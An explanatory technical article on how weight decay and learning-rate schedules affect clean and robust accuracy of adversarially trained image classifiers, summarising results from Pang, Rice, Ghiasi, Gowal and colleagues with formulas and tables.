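# Weight decay and learning-rate schedules in adversarial training

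## What are weight decay, learning-rate schedules and robust accuracy?

Adversarial training teaches a neural network, usually an image classifier, using images that an attack has already altered, so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image do not change the label the network assigns. An attacker who can compute how an ordinary classifier's output depends on each pixel can usually turn a correct label into a wrong one with a change too slight for a person to notice. Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images it still labels correctly when a named attack alters them within a stated limit. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

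The network learns through many small corrections to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each correction, and a schedule changes η during training. Weight decay, λ, sets how strongly each correction also shrinks the weights towards zero. Researchers have not agreed on schedules or on weight decay. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the settings used by 21 published methods. They found values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and training runs of 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the training images). If robust accuracy depends on these choices, one method can beat another just because of its settings.

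### The objective and the attack inside it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

min over w of E[ max over δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ], where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is an image, y its correct label, w the network's weights and δ the change that the attacker adds to the image. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over images. The attacker chooses δ to make the loss as large as possible (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses w to make the average of that largest loss as small as possible (the outer minimum). The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε.

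Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network at the speed that training needs, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of PGD is

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε )

The gradient ∇L at the current altered image x + δ shows which direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every value by the same amount α. If the total change to a value then exceeds the limit ε, PGD clips it back to ε, which is the projection in the method's name. For example, if ε is 8/255, α is 2/255, and the attack has already raised a pixel value by 7/255, a positive gradient brings the total increase to 9/255, and the clip reduces it to 8/255. A second clip keeps each altered pixel value within the valid image range.

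PGD-AT, the basic form of adversarial training, alternates between the two problems. For each small batch of images, it runs several PGD steps against the current network, then updates the weights using the gradient of the loss on the altered images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, use ten steps of size 2/255, a common choice. Training with N attack steps takes roughly N times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) in *Fast is better than free*.

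The main variant is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into two parts, the images that the network gets wrong anyway and the images that it gets right but that lie within reach of a decision boundary. Their objective has a term for each part, with f(x) for the network's output:

min over w of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

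The second term penalises any difference between the model's predictions on the clean and altered images, without using the correct label. β sets the strength of this penalty. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 88.64% to 84.92%, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 49.14% to 56.61%. They write β as 1/λ, but this λ is unrelated to weight decay.

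### The usual test, and its two figures

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is in colour and measures 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker is usually limited to ε = 8/255, which means it can raise or lower each colour value by up to eight levels on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. Two networks appear often, ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-34-10, a wide residual network of depth 34 with ten times as many filters per layer as the original design.

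When an attack fails on an image, a better attack might still succeed, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one and falls as the attack improves. PGD-10, which takes ten steps, needs less compute than the stricter AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. In the version of PGD-10 that Pang and colleagues use for testing, each step is 2/255 and the attack restarts five times from different points. Their baseline ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 53.58% under PGD-10, and the same network has 48.51% under AutoAttack.

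Croce and Hein attribute PGD's weakness partly to its fixed step size, with which the loss rises little after the first few iterations. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stalled. It then resumes from the altered image that produced that highest loss.

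PGD's other weakness comes from the cross-entropy loss it normally maximizes. The gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero as the probability the network gives the correct class approaches 1. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient does no harm unless the computer rounds it to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's raw scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein therefore wrote a second loss that divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that any such constant cancels. Weight decay affects the size of the weights and may also change the scale of the scores, so a comparison of λ values based on PGD alone is a little less reliable than one confirmed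 by AutoAttack.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with each loss and adds FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack, which searches at random using the network's scores but not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On a PGD-AT model from Rice and colleagues, the two Auto-PGD runs left 57.00% and 53.43% of test images correctly classified, FAB left 53.83% and Square Attack left 61.37%. All four together left 53.42%, almost the same as the second Auto-PGD run alone. On a defence by Xiao and colleagues, FAB failed completely and left 79.28%, while Square Attack left 20.44% and the four together left 18.50%.

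How much PGD overestimates robust accuracy depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. This held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, where AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. But AutoAttack lowered the reported figure by more than ten points for 13 of 49 published models. A PGD-10 figure from one paper therefore cannot be compared directly with an AutoAttack figure from another, and even two PGD figures may differ in the number of steps or restarts used.

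### What weight decay does to an update

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) corrects the weights after each batch. With weight decay the correction is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

where the gradient is now taken with respect to the weights. The second part moves the weights so as to lower the loss on the batch. The first part multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1, whatever the data. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 that number is 0.99995. CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 gives 391 updates per epoch, so a weight that the data never pushed in either direction would lose about 2% of its size per epoch. After the learning rate falls to 0.01 the loss is 0.2%. The product ηλ sets the rate of shrinkage, which is one reason to expect that the two settings act jointly.

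The same update follows from a penalty on large weights. Add (λ/2)‖w‖², half of λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. This is an L2 penalty, and its gradient is λw. Plain SGD on the new loss then gives

w − η(∇L + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

which is the weight-decay update exactly. Because of this identity many papers and software libraries use the two names interchangeably. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, point out that the identity has a condition attached. They define weight decay by the shrinkage per step, which is ηλ in the notation above, and for a given shrinkage the matching L2 coefficient changes whenever the learning rate does. A value of λ means little until one knows which convention it follows.

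Most of the experiments use SGD with momentum, which moves the weights along a running sum of past gradients. The usual software adds λw to the gradient before it enters that sum. At the common momentum value of 0.9 and a steady learning rate, momentum multiplies the total effect of both the gradient and the decay by about ten. The idle weight in the example above would then lose roughly 18% of its size per epoch instead of 2%. The relative strength of the decay and the data gradient stays the same.

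The equivalence does not hold for Adam, an adaptive optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the decay is added as an L2 penalty, Adam also divides the penalty's gradient, λw. When two weights are the same size but one typically has gradients around 1 and the other around 0.01, λw is the same for both before the division but a hundred times smaller for the first afterwards. Weights with large gradients therefore decay very little. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no L2 coefficient restores the equivalence if the optimiser scales different weights' gradients differently.

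Their correction, AdamW, takes the decay out of the division:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · m / (√v + c)

Here m is the running average of the gradient, v is the running average of its square, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every weight now shrinks by the same proportion. On ordinary image classification, with no attacker, the reported test error is 15% lower in relative terms than with Adam and an L2 penalty.

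### Four learning-rate schedules

A high learning rate moves the weights quickly but keeps them fluctuating, while a low one lets them settle. Schedules differ in when and how they move between the two. Rice and colleagues fully define the schedules they compare on CIFAR-10. Four of these run for 200 epochs and are given below, where t is the number of epochs completed.

| Schedule | Learning rate η(t) | t = 50 | t = 100 | t = 150 |
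|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | 0.1 until t = 100, then 0.01 until t = 150, then 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0.001 |
| Linear | 0.1 until t = 100, then 0.1 − 0.09(t − 100)/50 until t = 150, then 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Cosine | 0.05 · (1 + cos(πt/200)) | 0.085 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Cyclic | 0.2 · t/80 until t = 80, then 0.2 · (200 − t)/120 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The arrows mark the piecewise schedule's two drops, halfway and three quarters of the way through training. The cosine formula comes from *SGDR* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2016), where the rate repeatedly falls along the curve from a maximum to a minimum and then jumps back up. The version in the table falls once, from 0.1 to zero, without restarting. The cyclic schedule rises from zero to a peak of 0.2 two fifths of the way through training, then falls in a straight line. Rice and colleagues took this peak from Wong and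 colleagues, who had used a cyclic schedule to shorten training.

The schedules also differ in their learning rate averaged over the whole run, which is about 0.05 for piecewise and cosine, 0.066 for linear and 0.1 for cyclic. At the same λ, the cyclic run therefore applies about twice as much total weight decay as the piecewise or cosine run. The cosine and cyclic runs end at a learning rate of zero, and the linear run ends at 0.01.

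### Best and final checkpoints

Robust overfitting is a fall in robust accuracy on test images while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In ordinary training, the last saved model, or checkpoint, is usually about as good as any earlier one, but in adversarial training the checkpoints from a single run can differ widely. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy during training, and the final checkpoint is the model at the end. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues measured robust accuracy under PGD-10 of 56.8% at the best checkpoint and an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs.

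A robust accuracy reported without its checkpoint could be either of those numbers. The ranking of two settings may also change between their best and final checkpoints, if the one with the higher peak loses more accuracy afterward. Pang and colleagues report results from the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score on the test images slightly overstates its accuracy, because the same images are used to select and evaluate the model. Proper early stopping selects the checkpoint by robust accuracy on images held out from training. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images with a ResNet-18 and reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score.

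## How much does the weight-decay value change robust accuracy?

Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.0005 can add about seven percentage points of robust accuracy under PGD-10 while barely changing clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues found this while investigating why PGD-AT, even without early stopping, had scored much higher for Rice and colleagues than for Mądry and colleagues. Rice's group had used a λ of 0.0005 and Mądry's group had used 0.0002. Of the 21 published methods whose settings Pang and colleagues collected, four used 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005.

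They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, changing only the weight decay λ between runs. Each run lasted 110 epochs in batches of 128, using SGD with momentum. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 105. They then ran AutoAttack on the checkpoint from each run that had the highest accuracy under PGD-10. The table lists the results, along with those for two training methods that need less compute.

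| Method and network | λ | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| | 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| | 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| PGD-AT, WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| | 0.0002 | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
| | 0.0005 | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |
| FastAT, WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 82.19 | 47.47 | 42.99 |
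| | 0.0005 | 82.93 | 48.48 | 44.06 |
| FreeAT, WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 87.42 | 47.66 | 44.24 |
| | 0.0005 | 88.17 | 48.90 | 45.66 |

On WRN-34-10, the three clean accuracies are within 0.3 points of each other. A researcher who tuned λ on clean accuracy would have picked 0.0002 and lost 4.5 points of accuracy under PGD-10.

### Seven points or three and a half

The seven-point difference in robust accuracy is between the lowest and highest common values of λ, measured with PGD-10, the weaker of the two attacks. With AutoAttack, the difference is 5.8 points instead of 7.2. Most published methods used 0.0002 or 0.0005, and the difference between those two values is 4.5 points with PGD-10 and 3.5 with AutoAttack. The 3.5-point difference is more relevant for judging whether λ could have distorted a comparison between two typical methods.

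PGD-10 accuracy overstates the benefit of weight decay because the gap between it and the lower AutoAttack accuracy grows with the weight-decay value λ. On WRN-34-10, the gap is 3.0 points at λ = 0.0001 and 4.4 points at 0.0005. On WRN-34-20, it grows from 2.2 points to 4.3. Gradients that round to zero probably do not explain this growth, since they would be expected at low λ and would inflate PGD-10 accuracy there instead.

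WRN-34-20 has twice as many filters per layer as WRN-34-10 and roughly four times as many weights. At a fixed weight decay λ, the extra width raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.0005 adds 5.7 points on the wider network without adding computation.

Pang and colleagues also changed several other settings while holding λ at 0.0005. They softened the training labels, replaced the activation function (the nonlinear function between layers), and changed how the network normalises its internal values during the attack. Across seven combinations of these changes on WRN-34-10, AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 51.9% and 53.0%, a much smaller difference than changing λ made.

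The effect is much smaller for FastAT and FreeAT. FastAT, from Wong and colleagues, replaces the multi-step attack with a single step. FreeAT, from Shafahi and colleagues, trains on each batch several times in a row and uses each gradient computation to update both the attack and the weights. Raising λ from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased AutoAttack accuracy by 1.1 points for FastAT and 1.4 for FreeAT, and clean accuracy by about 0.7 points for both. Pang and colleagues take this as a sign that their advice generalises. The effect does have the same direction for these methods and for TRADES, but a change of about one point is weak evidence of high sensitivity to weight decay.

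FastAT and FreeAT differ from PGD-AT in attack, schedule and length, so the table cannot show which of these shrinks the effect of weight decay. Length is a plausible cause. The FastAT run lasts 15 epochs at an average learning rate of about 0.1, while the PGD-AT run trains for 100 epochs at 0.1. Under FastAT, weight decay therefore has far less time to act on the weights, and the network has less time to overfit.

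### Values above 0.0005

The largest of the three λ values gave the best result, so the comparison doesn't show whether an even larger one would do better. Rice and colleagues had already tried larger values while looking for alternatives to early stopping. They trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with the piecewise schedule and λ set to 0.0005, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. They found that no value matched early stopping when training ran to the end. The lower values still allowed robust overfitting. At the highest values, test error matched training error, but only because the network also fitted the training images badly.

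The best λ and its final robust error are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. A figure caption gives λ = 0.005 and the main text gives 0.05, both with a final error of 55.2%. Rice and colleagues left both values of λ in the published conference version. A table in the preprint's appendix gives the final error as 51.4%, but it also lists an error of 46.4% at the best checkpoint and a difference of 8.8 points between best and final, which fits 55.2%. However, the main text describes 55.2% as the best result from any penalty on the weights, and only 51.4% would be lower than the 53.0% reached with a penalty on their absolute size.

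Both versions of the result give the same error for the best checkpoint at the larger λ, 46.4%, which means a robust accuracy of 53.6%. The best checkpoint at the ordinary setting of 0.0005 reached 53.3%, so with early stopping, a larger λ added only 0.3 percentage points on this network. The search could have missed a better value because it tested nothing between 0.0005 and 0.005.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) tested values in that gap in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*. Their method resets λ at every step, and they needed a well-tuned fixed λ to compare it with. They tried 17 fixed values from 0.00005 to 0.005, each about a third larger than the one before, including seven strictly between 0.0005 and 0.005. They tried about twice as many values for the fixed λ as for their own method, though they had little incentive to make the baseline look good.

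They trained their networks for 200 epochs against a seven-step PGD attack, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to zero on a cosine schedule. They held out 10% of the training images and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on those images under a three-step attack. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, the best weight decay was 0.00089, a little under twice the usual 0.0005.

That network reached 45.19% under AutoAttack, seven points lower than the WRN-34-10 that Pang and colleagues trained with an untuned λ of 0.0005. The two setups also differ in schedule, depth, amount of training data, number of attack steps and the attack used to choose the checkpoint, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause. Still, a careful search over λ did not make up for the other differences.

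### What too little and too much decay do to the loss

The cross-entropy loss on attacked images usually falls fastest when the weights grow, but larger weights increase the L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖². λ sets the strength of this penalty relative to the cross-entropy.

Ghiasi and colleagues plotted this tradeoff for three values of λ on CIFAR-10. At the smallest value, the training loss kept falling, but the loss on attacked held-out images fell and then rose, and robust accuracy on those images stopped improving steadily. At the largest value, the held-out loss did not turn upward, but the training loss stayed high and robust accuracy ended lower because the network underfitted the data. At 0.00089, the best of the 17 values, the held-out loss still rose late in training, so tuning λ gave the best balance between overfitting and underfitting but did not eliminate overfitting.

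Their reported losses show how far the fitting went. For the best CIFAR-10 network the total training loss was 0.58 and the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, was 35.58. The penalty is then

(0.00089 / 2) × 35.58² ≈ 0.56

which leaves only about 0.02 for the cross-entropy. A loss that low means the network typically gave the correct class a probability of about 98% on attacked training images. On test images under AutoAttack it was right less than half the time. The same subtraction for Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 classes, leaves a cross-entropy of about 2.9, so that network was still far from fitting its training images at its own best λ. The best λ therefore does not correspond to any fixed degree of fit.

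The learning curves from Pang and colleagues follow the same pattern at lower values. With λ at 0.0001 or 0.0002, WRN-34-10 learned faster at first than with 0.0005 but began to overfit earlier. Lowering the learning rate before overfitting began did not close the gap in robust accuracy. In training without an attacker, all three values led to similar final accuracy.

They also plotted the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. Each plot shows a flat slice through the space of possible images around one test image. One axis follows the change that PGD-10 found, the other follows a random direction, and the colours mark where the prediction is still correct. At λ = 0.0005 the boundary lay further from the image than at lower values of λ. This is consistent with the accuracy figures, but the plots cover only a handful of images and include no measured distances.

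### The best value on other datasets

Ghiasi and colleagues repeated the search on five more datasets. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has images of 64 by 64 pixels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, FashionMNIST contains images of clothing, and Flowers contains photographs of flowers. The table lists the most robust network for each dataset.

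| Dataset | Network | Best fixed λ | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 0.00089 | 84.31 | 45.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 0.0005 | 60.15 | 22.53 |
| Tiny ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 0.00211 | 47.87 | 16.73 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 92.04 | 44.16 |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.00089 | 83.96 | 78.73 |
| Flowers | ResNet-18 | 0.005 | 90.98 | 32.35 |

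The best values differ by a factor of 10,000, but only by a factor of 10 without SVHN. SVHN's best λ, 5 × 10⁻⁷, is close to no weight decay at all. Under SGD with momentum, a weight that received no gradient from the loss would shrink by less than 3% over the entire SVHN run at this value, whereas at 0.00089 it would shrink to almost zero. The SVHN value is a hundred times smaller than the lowest of the 17 values in the grid, and the paper gives no reason for searching below the grid. The best value for Flowers is the highest in the grid, so the true optimum could be higher still.

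The rows differ in network as well as dataset, and the last three use smaller networks. When Ghiasi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best λ was again 0.00089. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.00211 for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, about four times the value for WRN-28-10. CIFAR-100 therefore appears to need less decay than CIFAR-10 on WRN-28-10 but more on ResNet-18, so the dataset alone isn't enough to predict the best λ.

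On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, Ghiasi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 using FreeAT with a perturbation limit of ε = 4/255. They report results for four values of λ, from 0.000004 to 0.000007. The best, 0.000005, gave a robust accuracy of 26.7%, and the other three gave between 25.7% and 26.0%. They note that training at this scale underfits, so there is little overfitting for weight decay to prevent. That would explain why the best λ is about a hundred times smaller than on CIFAR, although the training method also changed.

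The effect of weight decay can depend as much on the activation function as on the dataset. Pang and colleagues used λ = 0.00005 for four alternatives to ReLU because 0.0005 gave much worse results with them. Unlike ReLU, all four can output negative values. Even at the lower λ, they reached only 49.1% to 52.1% accuracy under PGD-10 on a ResNet-18, compared with 53.6% for ReLU at 0.0005.

### Single runs and repeated searches

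Training the same network twice with different random starting weights gives slightly different accuracies, so a difference between two single runs may be partly luck. Pang and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. Ghiasi and colleagues do the same in their adversarial experiments, although they averaged several runs in some tests of ordinary training. Rice and colleagues print a margin next to their final errors, but it is the standard deviation over the last five epochs of one run, so it doesn't measure variation between runs.

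The appendix to Ghiasi and colleagues' paper offers a rough substitute. While testing other attack limits and training lengths, they searched twice more for the best λ at the standard limit of 8/255 and the standard 200 epochs. Including the main result, that makes three searches of nominally the same setup. On CIFAR-10, the best λ was 0.00089 in one search and 0.00158 in the other two, and the AutoAttack accuracies were 45.2%, 44.7% and 45.7%. On CIFAR-100, the best λ was 0.0005 in two searches and 0.00158 in the other, with accuracies between 22.2% and 22.5%.

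Near the best λ, values that differ by a factor of two or three can be practically tied, so quoting a best λ to two significant figures is more precise than the evidence allows. Repeating the same search also moved the best accuracy by up to one point. The differences of 3.5 and 5.8 points that Pang and colleagues found for PGD-AT are well beyond that variation, as are similar differences on WRN-34-20. The one-point shifts for FastAT and FreeAT are not, and neither is the 0.3-point gain that Rice and colleagues got from a larger λ.

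Training length also moves the best λ, at least on CIFAR-100. For WRN-28-10, the searches gave these results.

| Epochs | CIFAR-10: best λ | AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100: best λ | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00158 | 48.0 | 0.00211 | 25.1 |
| 100 | 0.00211 | 46.6 | 0.00281 | 23.4 |
| 200 | 0.00158 | 45.7 | 0.0005 | 22.2 |
| 300 | 0.00089 | 44.5 | 0.00028 | 22.3 |

On CIFAR-100, the best λ falls tenfold when training is lengthened from 100 to 300 epochs, a larger change than the repeated searches suggest would occur by chance. On CIFAR-10 it falls by little more than half, which could be noise. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops by 3.5 points from the shortest run to the longest, even with λ retuned for each length and the best checkpoint chosen on held-out images. This drop is as large as the difference in AutoAttack accuracy between λ = 0.0002 and λ = 0.0005 in Pang and colleagues'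 experiments.

Attack strength had a less regular effect on the best λ. As the perturbation limit rose from 2/255 to 16/255, the best λ on CIFAR-10 moved between 0.00089 and 0.00158 with no clear trend. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.00067 at the smallest limit and 0.00281 at the largest, with a dip in between.

### A new optimiser with an old λ

A λ that suits one setup can hide the benefit of changing something else in that setup. Ghiasi and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-100 with ASAM, an optimiser from Kwon and colleagues. ASAM uses the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, rather than at the current weights as SGD does, and so favours weights whose surroundings also have a low loss.

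Their WRN-28-10 reached 22.53% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with SGD for 200 epochs at λ = 0.0005. With ASAM and the same λ, it reached 22.55% in 100 epochs, but clean accuracy fell from 60.15% to 58.09%. They then searched for λ again with ASAM and settled on 0.00281, which raised AutoAttack accuracy to 26.38% and clean accuracy to 62.24%.

The extra 3.8 points came entirely from changing λ, but the optimiser may not be why λ needed to change. With plain SGD, the best λ for a 100-epoch run was also 0.00281, which gave 23.4%. The original value of 0.0005 came from runs twice as long. At the same run length and λ, ASAM is about three points better than SGD, a benefit that did not appear in the first comparison.

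## How much does the learning-rate schedule change robust accuracy?

Replacing a piecewise schedule with a cosine one can lower robust accuracy by about three percentage points, even when researchers keep the best checkpoint of each run. Training for too long after the learning rate drops can lower it by eight points.

### Robust accuracy after the rate drops

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 100 epochs. When they lowered the rate to 0.01, robust error dropped sharply and soon reached 43.2%. It then rose for the rest of the run, despite another rate drop at epoch 150, and ended at 51.4%. Clean test error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% over the same period, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss of robustness.

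The same thing happened with other datasets and training methods. The table gives accuracies under an attack limit of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Method and dataset | Robust, best checkpoint (%) | Robust, final (%) | Clean, best checkpoint (%) | Clean, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.0 | 49.4 | 84.1 | 85.0 |
| FastAT, CIFAR-10 | 46.3 | 40.2 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
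| PGD-AT, CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| PGD-AT, SVHN | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| PGD-AT, ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a publicly released model, and they are much noisier than the others. Robust accuracy over the last five epochs had a standard deviation of almost nine points.

Overfitting can begin before a scheduled drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues started at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 on SVHN, robust accuracy began to fall before the rate had changed. They suggest that the rate was already below the level at which overfitting starts. Their ImageNet runs are consistent with this. The model in the table had already trained at 0.001, and it gradually got worse without any further drop. Another ImageNet model, trained against a different kind of attack limit, stayed about level until they lowered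 its rate to 0.001. A low rate therefore seems to matter more than the sudden change.

Later work has reproduced the CIFAR-10 curve. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT peaks right after the learning-rate drop at epoch 100, then declines. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares attack limits from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and reports a much milder decline at 2/255.

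### Piecewise against smoother schedules

If the decline comes just after a sudden drop in the learning rate, a gentler schedule might prevent it. Rice and colleagues tested this on a pre-activation ResNet-18, which normalises values before each convolution instead of after. They compared piecewise, linear, cosine and cyclic schedules over 200 epochs. They also tested a "multiple decay" schedule, which starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.01 every 50 epochs for 500 epochs.

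None of the smoother schedules prevented overfitting. With the linear, cosine and multiple-decay schedules, robust error fell more gradually and then rose again, and its lowest point was always higher than with the piecewise schedule. With the cyclic schedule, robust accuracy improved as the learning rate rose and again as it fell, each time until overfitting limited further gains. The best cyclic checkpoint came near the end of training, but its robust accuracy was also below the piecewise schedule's peak. Stretching the cycle to 300 epochs made both the best and final checkpoints worse.

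Rice and colleagues plotted these curves but did not list the peaks. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) give numbers for a similar comparison in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.0005, chose each checkpoint by its robust accuracy on held-out images, and tested it with a set of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. Their exponential schedule lowers the rate by a constant factor every five epochs, from 0.1 to 0.001. They repeated the comparison with 500,000 extra training images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

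| Schedule | Robust (%) | Robust, extra images (%) | Clean (%) | Clean, extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | 50.80 | 58.41 | 84.85 | 90.93 |
| Cosine | 47.49 | 57.87 | 83.90 | 91.28 |
| Exponential | 47.73 | 56.56 | 83.39 | 91.08 |

With CIFAR-10 alone, the piecewise schedule leads by 3.1 to 3.3 points in robust accuracy. This gap is unlikely to be due to luck, because Gowal and colleagues trained the piecewise baseline ten times and its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points. The schedules are hard to separate on clean accuracy, which differs by at most 1.5 points and had a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

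The extra images shrink the piecewise schedule's lead to 0.5 points over cosine and 1.9 over exponential. This fits a simple explanation of why a sudden drop helps. A low rate lets the weights settle, which raises robust accuracy, but it also lets the network overfit. A piecewise schedule moves to the low rate at once, so robust accuracy rises before the network overfits much, whereas on a smooth schedule overfitting can begin while the rate is still falling. More training images reduce overfitting, so the choice of schedule matters less.

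Gowal and colleagues tried to tune all three schedules but did not rule out that a better smooth schedule exists, or that the best one depends on the network and the training method. The piecewise schedule has remained common. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses it with the same λ, dividing the learning rate by ten halfway through initial training and again three quarters of the way through.

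The choice of schedule may also explain part of the seven-point gap between the WRN-28-10 that Ghiasi and colleagues trained with a carefully tuned λ and the WRN-34-10 of Pang and colleagues. Ghiasi and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points, almost half of the gap, when Gowal and colleagues tried it on the same network.

In this setup, the schedule mattered more than the usual choices of λ. Gowal and colleagues varied λ under the piecewise schedule and got robust accuracies of 50.72% at 0.0001, 50.80% at 0.0005 and 50.44% at 0.001. Accuracy fell substantially only at more extreme values, to 45.74% at zero and 47.61% at 0.005. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added less than 0.1 points here, whereas the same change added 5.8 points under AutoAttack for Pang and colleagues. The schedule doesn't obviously explain the disagreement, because both groups used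 batches of 128, trained at a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs before the first drop, and scored an early checkpoint. Their networks differ slightly in depth, and they wrote their code in different software. Until someone finds the cause, the larger gain is best treated as specific to the setup that produced it.

### Tuning the drop

Rice and colleagues next adjusted the piecewise schedule, again on the ResNet-18, changing one setting at a time. They recorded the lowest robust error during training, which was 46.7% with the default values. They left out the last 50 epochs because most of the overfitting happens soon after the first learning-rate drop.

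| Setting | Default | Best robust error at other values |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch of the drop | 100 | 60: 47.4%; 70: 47.3%; 80: 46.9%; 90: 47.3% |
| Rate before the drop | 0.1 | 0.06: 47.4%; 0.08: 46.7%; 0.3: 48.7%; 0.5: 51.0% |
| Rate after the drop | 0.01 | 0.006: 46.0%; 0.008: 46.1%; 0.03: 47.8%; 0.05: 49.3% |

Moderate changes to the schedule make little difference. Dropping the rate 40 epochs earlier or starting at 0.06 lowers robust accuracy by 0.7 points. Large changes lower it much more, by 2.6 points for a final rate of 0.05 and 4.3 points for a starting rate of 0.5.

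Only lowering the final rate improved on the default, by at most 0.7 points. Each figure comes from a single run, and the best of twelve alternatives will tend to look good partly by chance. However, error rises steadily across all five final rates, from 46.0% at 0.006 to 49.3% at 0.05, and chance alone is unlikely to produce that order. Rice and colleagues tested no final rate below 0.006, so the best one could be lower still.

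High robust accuracy requires a moderate learning rate before the drop as well as a low one after it, so a bigger drop isn't better in itself. The worst result in the table came from dropping the rate from 0.5 to 0.01, a factor of 50, while the best came from dropping it from 0.1 to 0.006, a factor of about 17.

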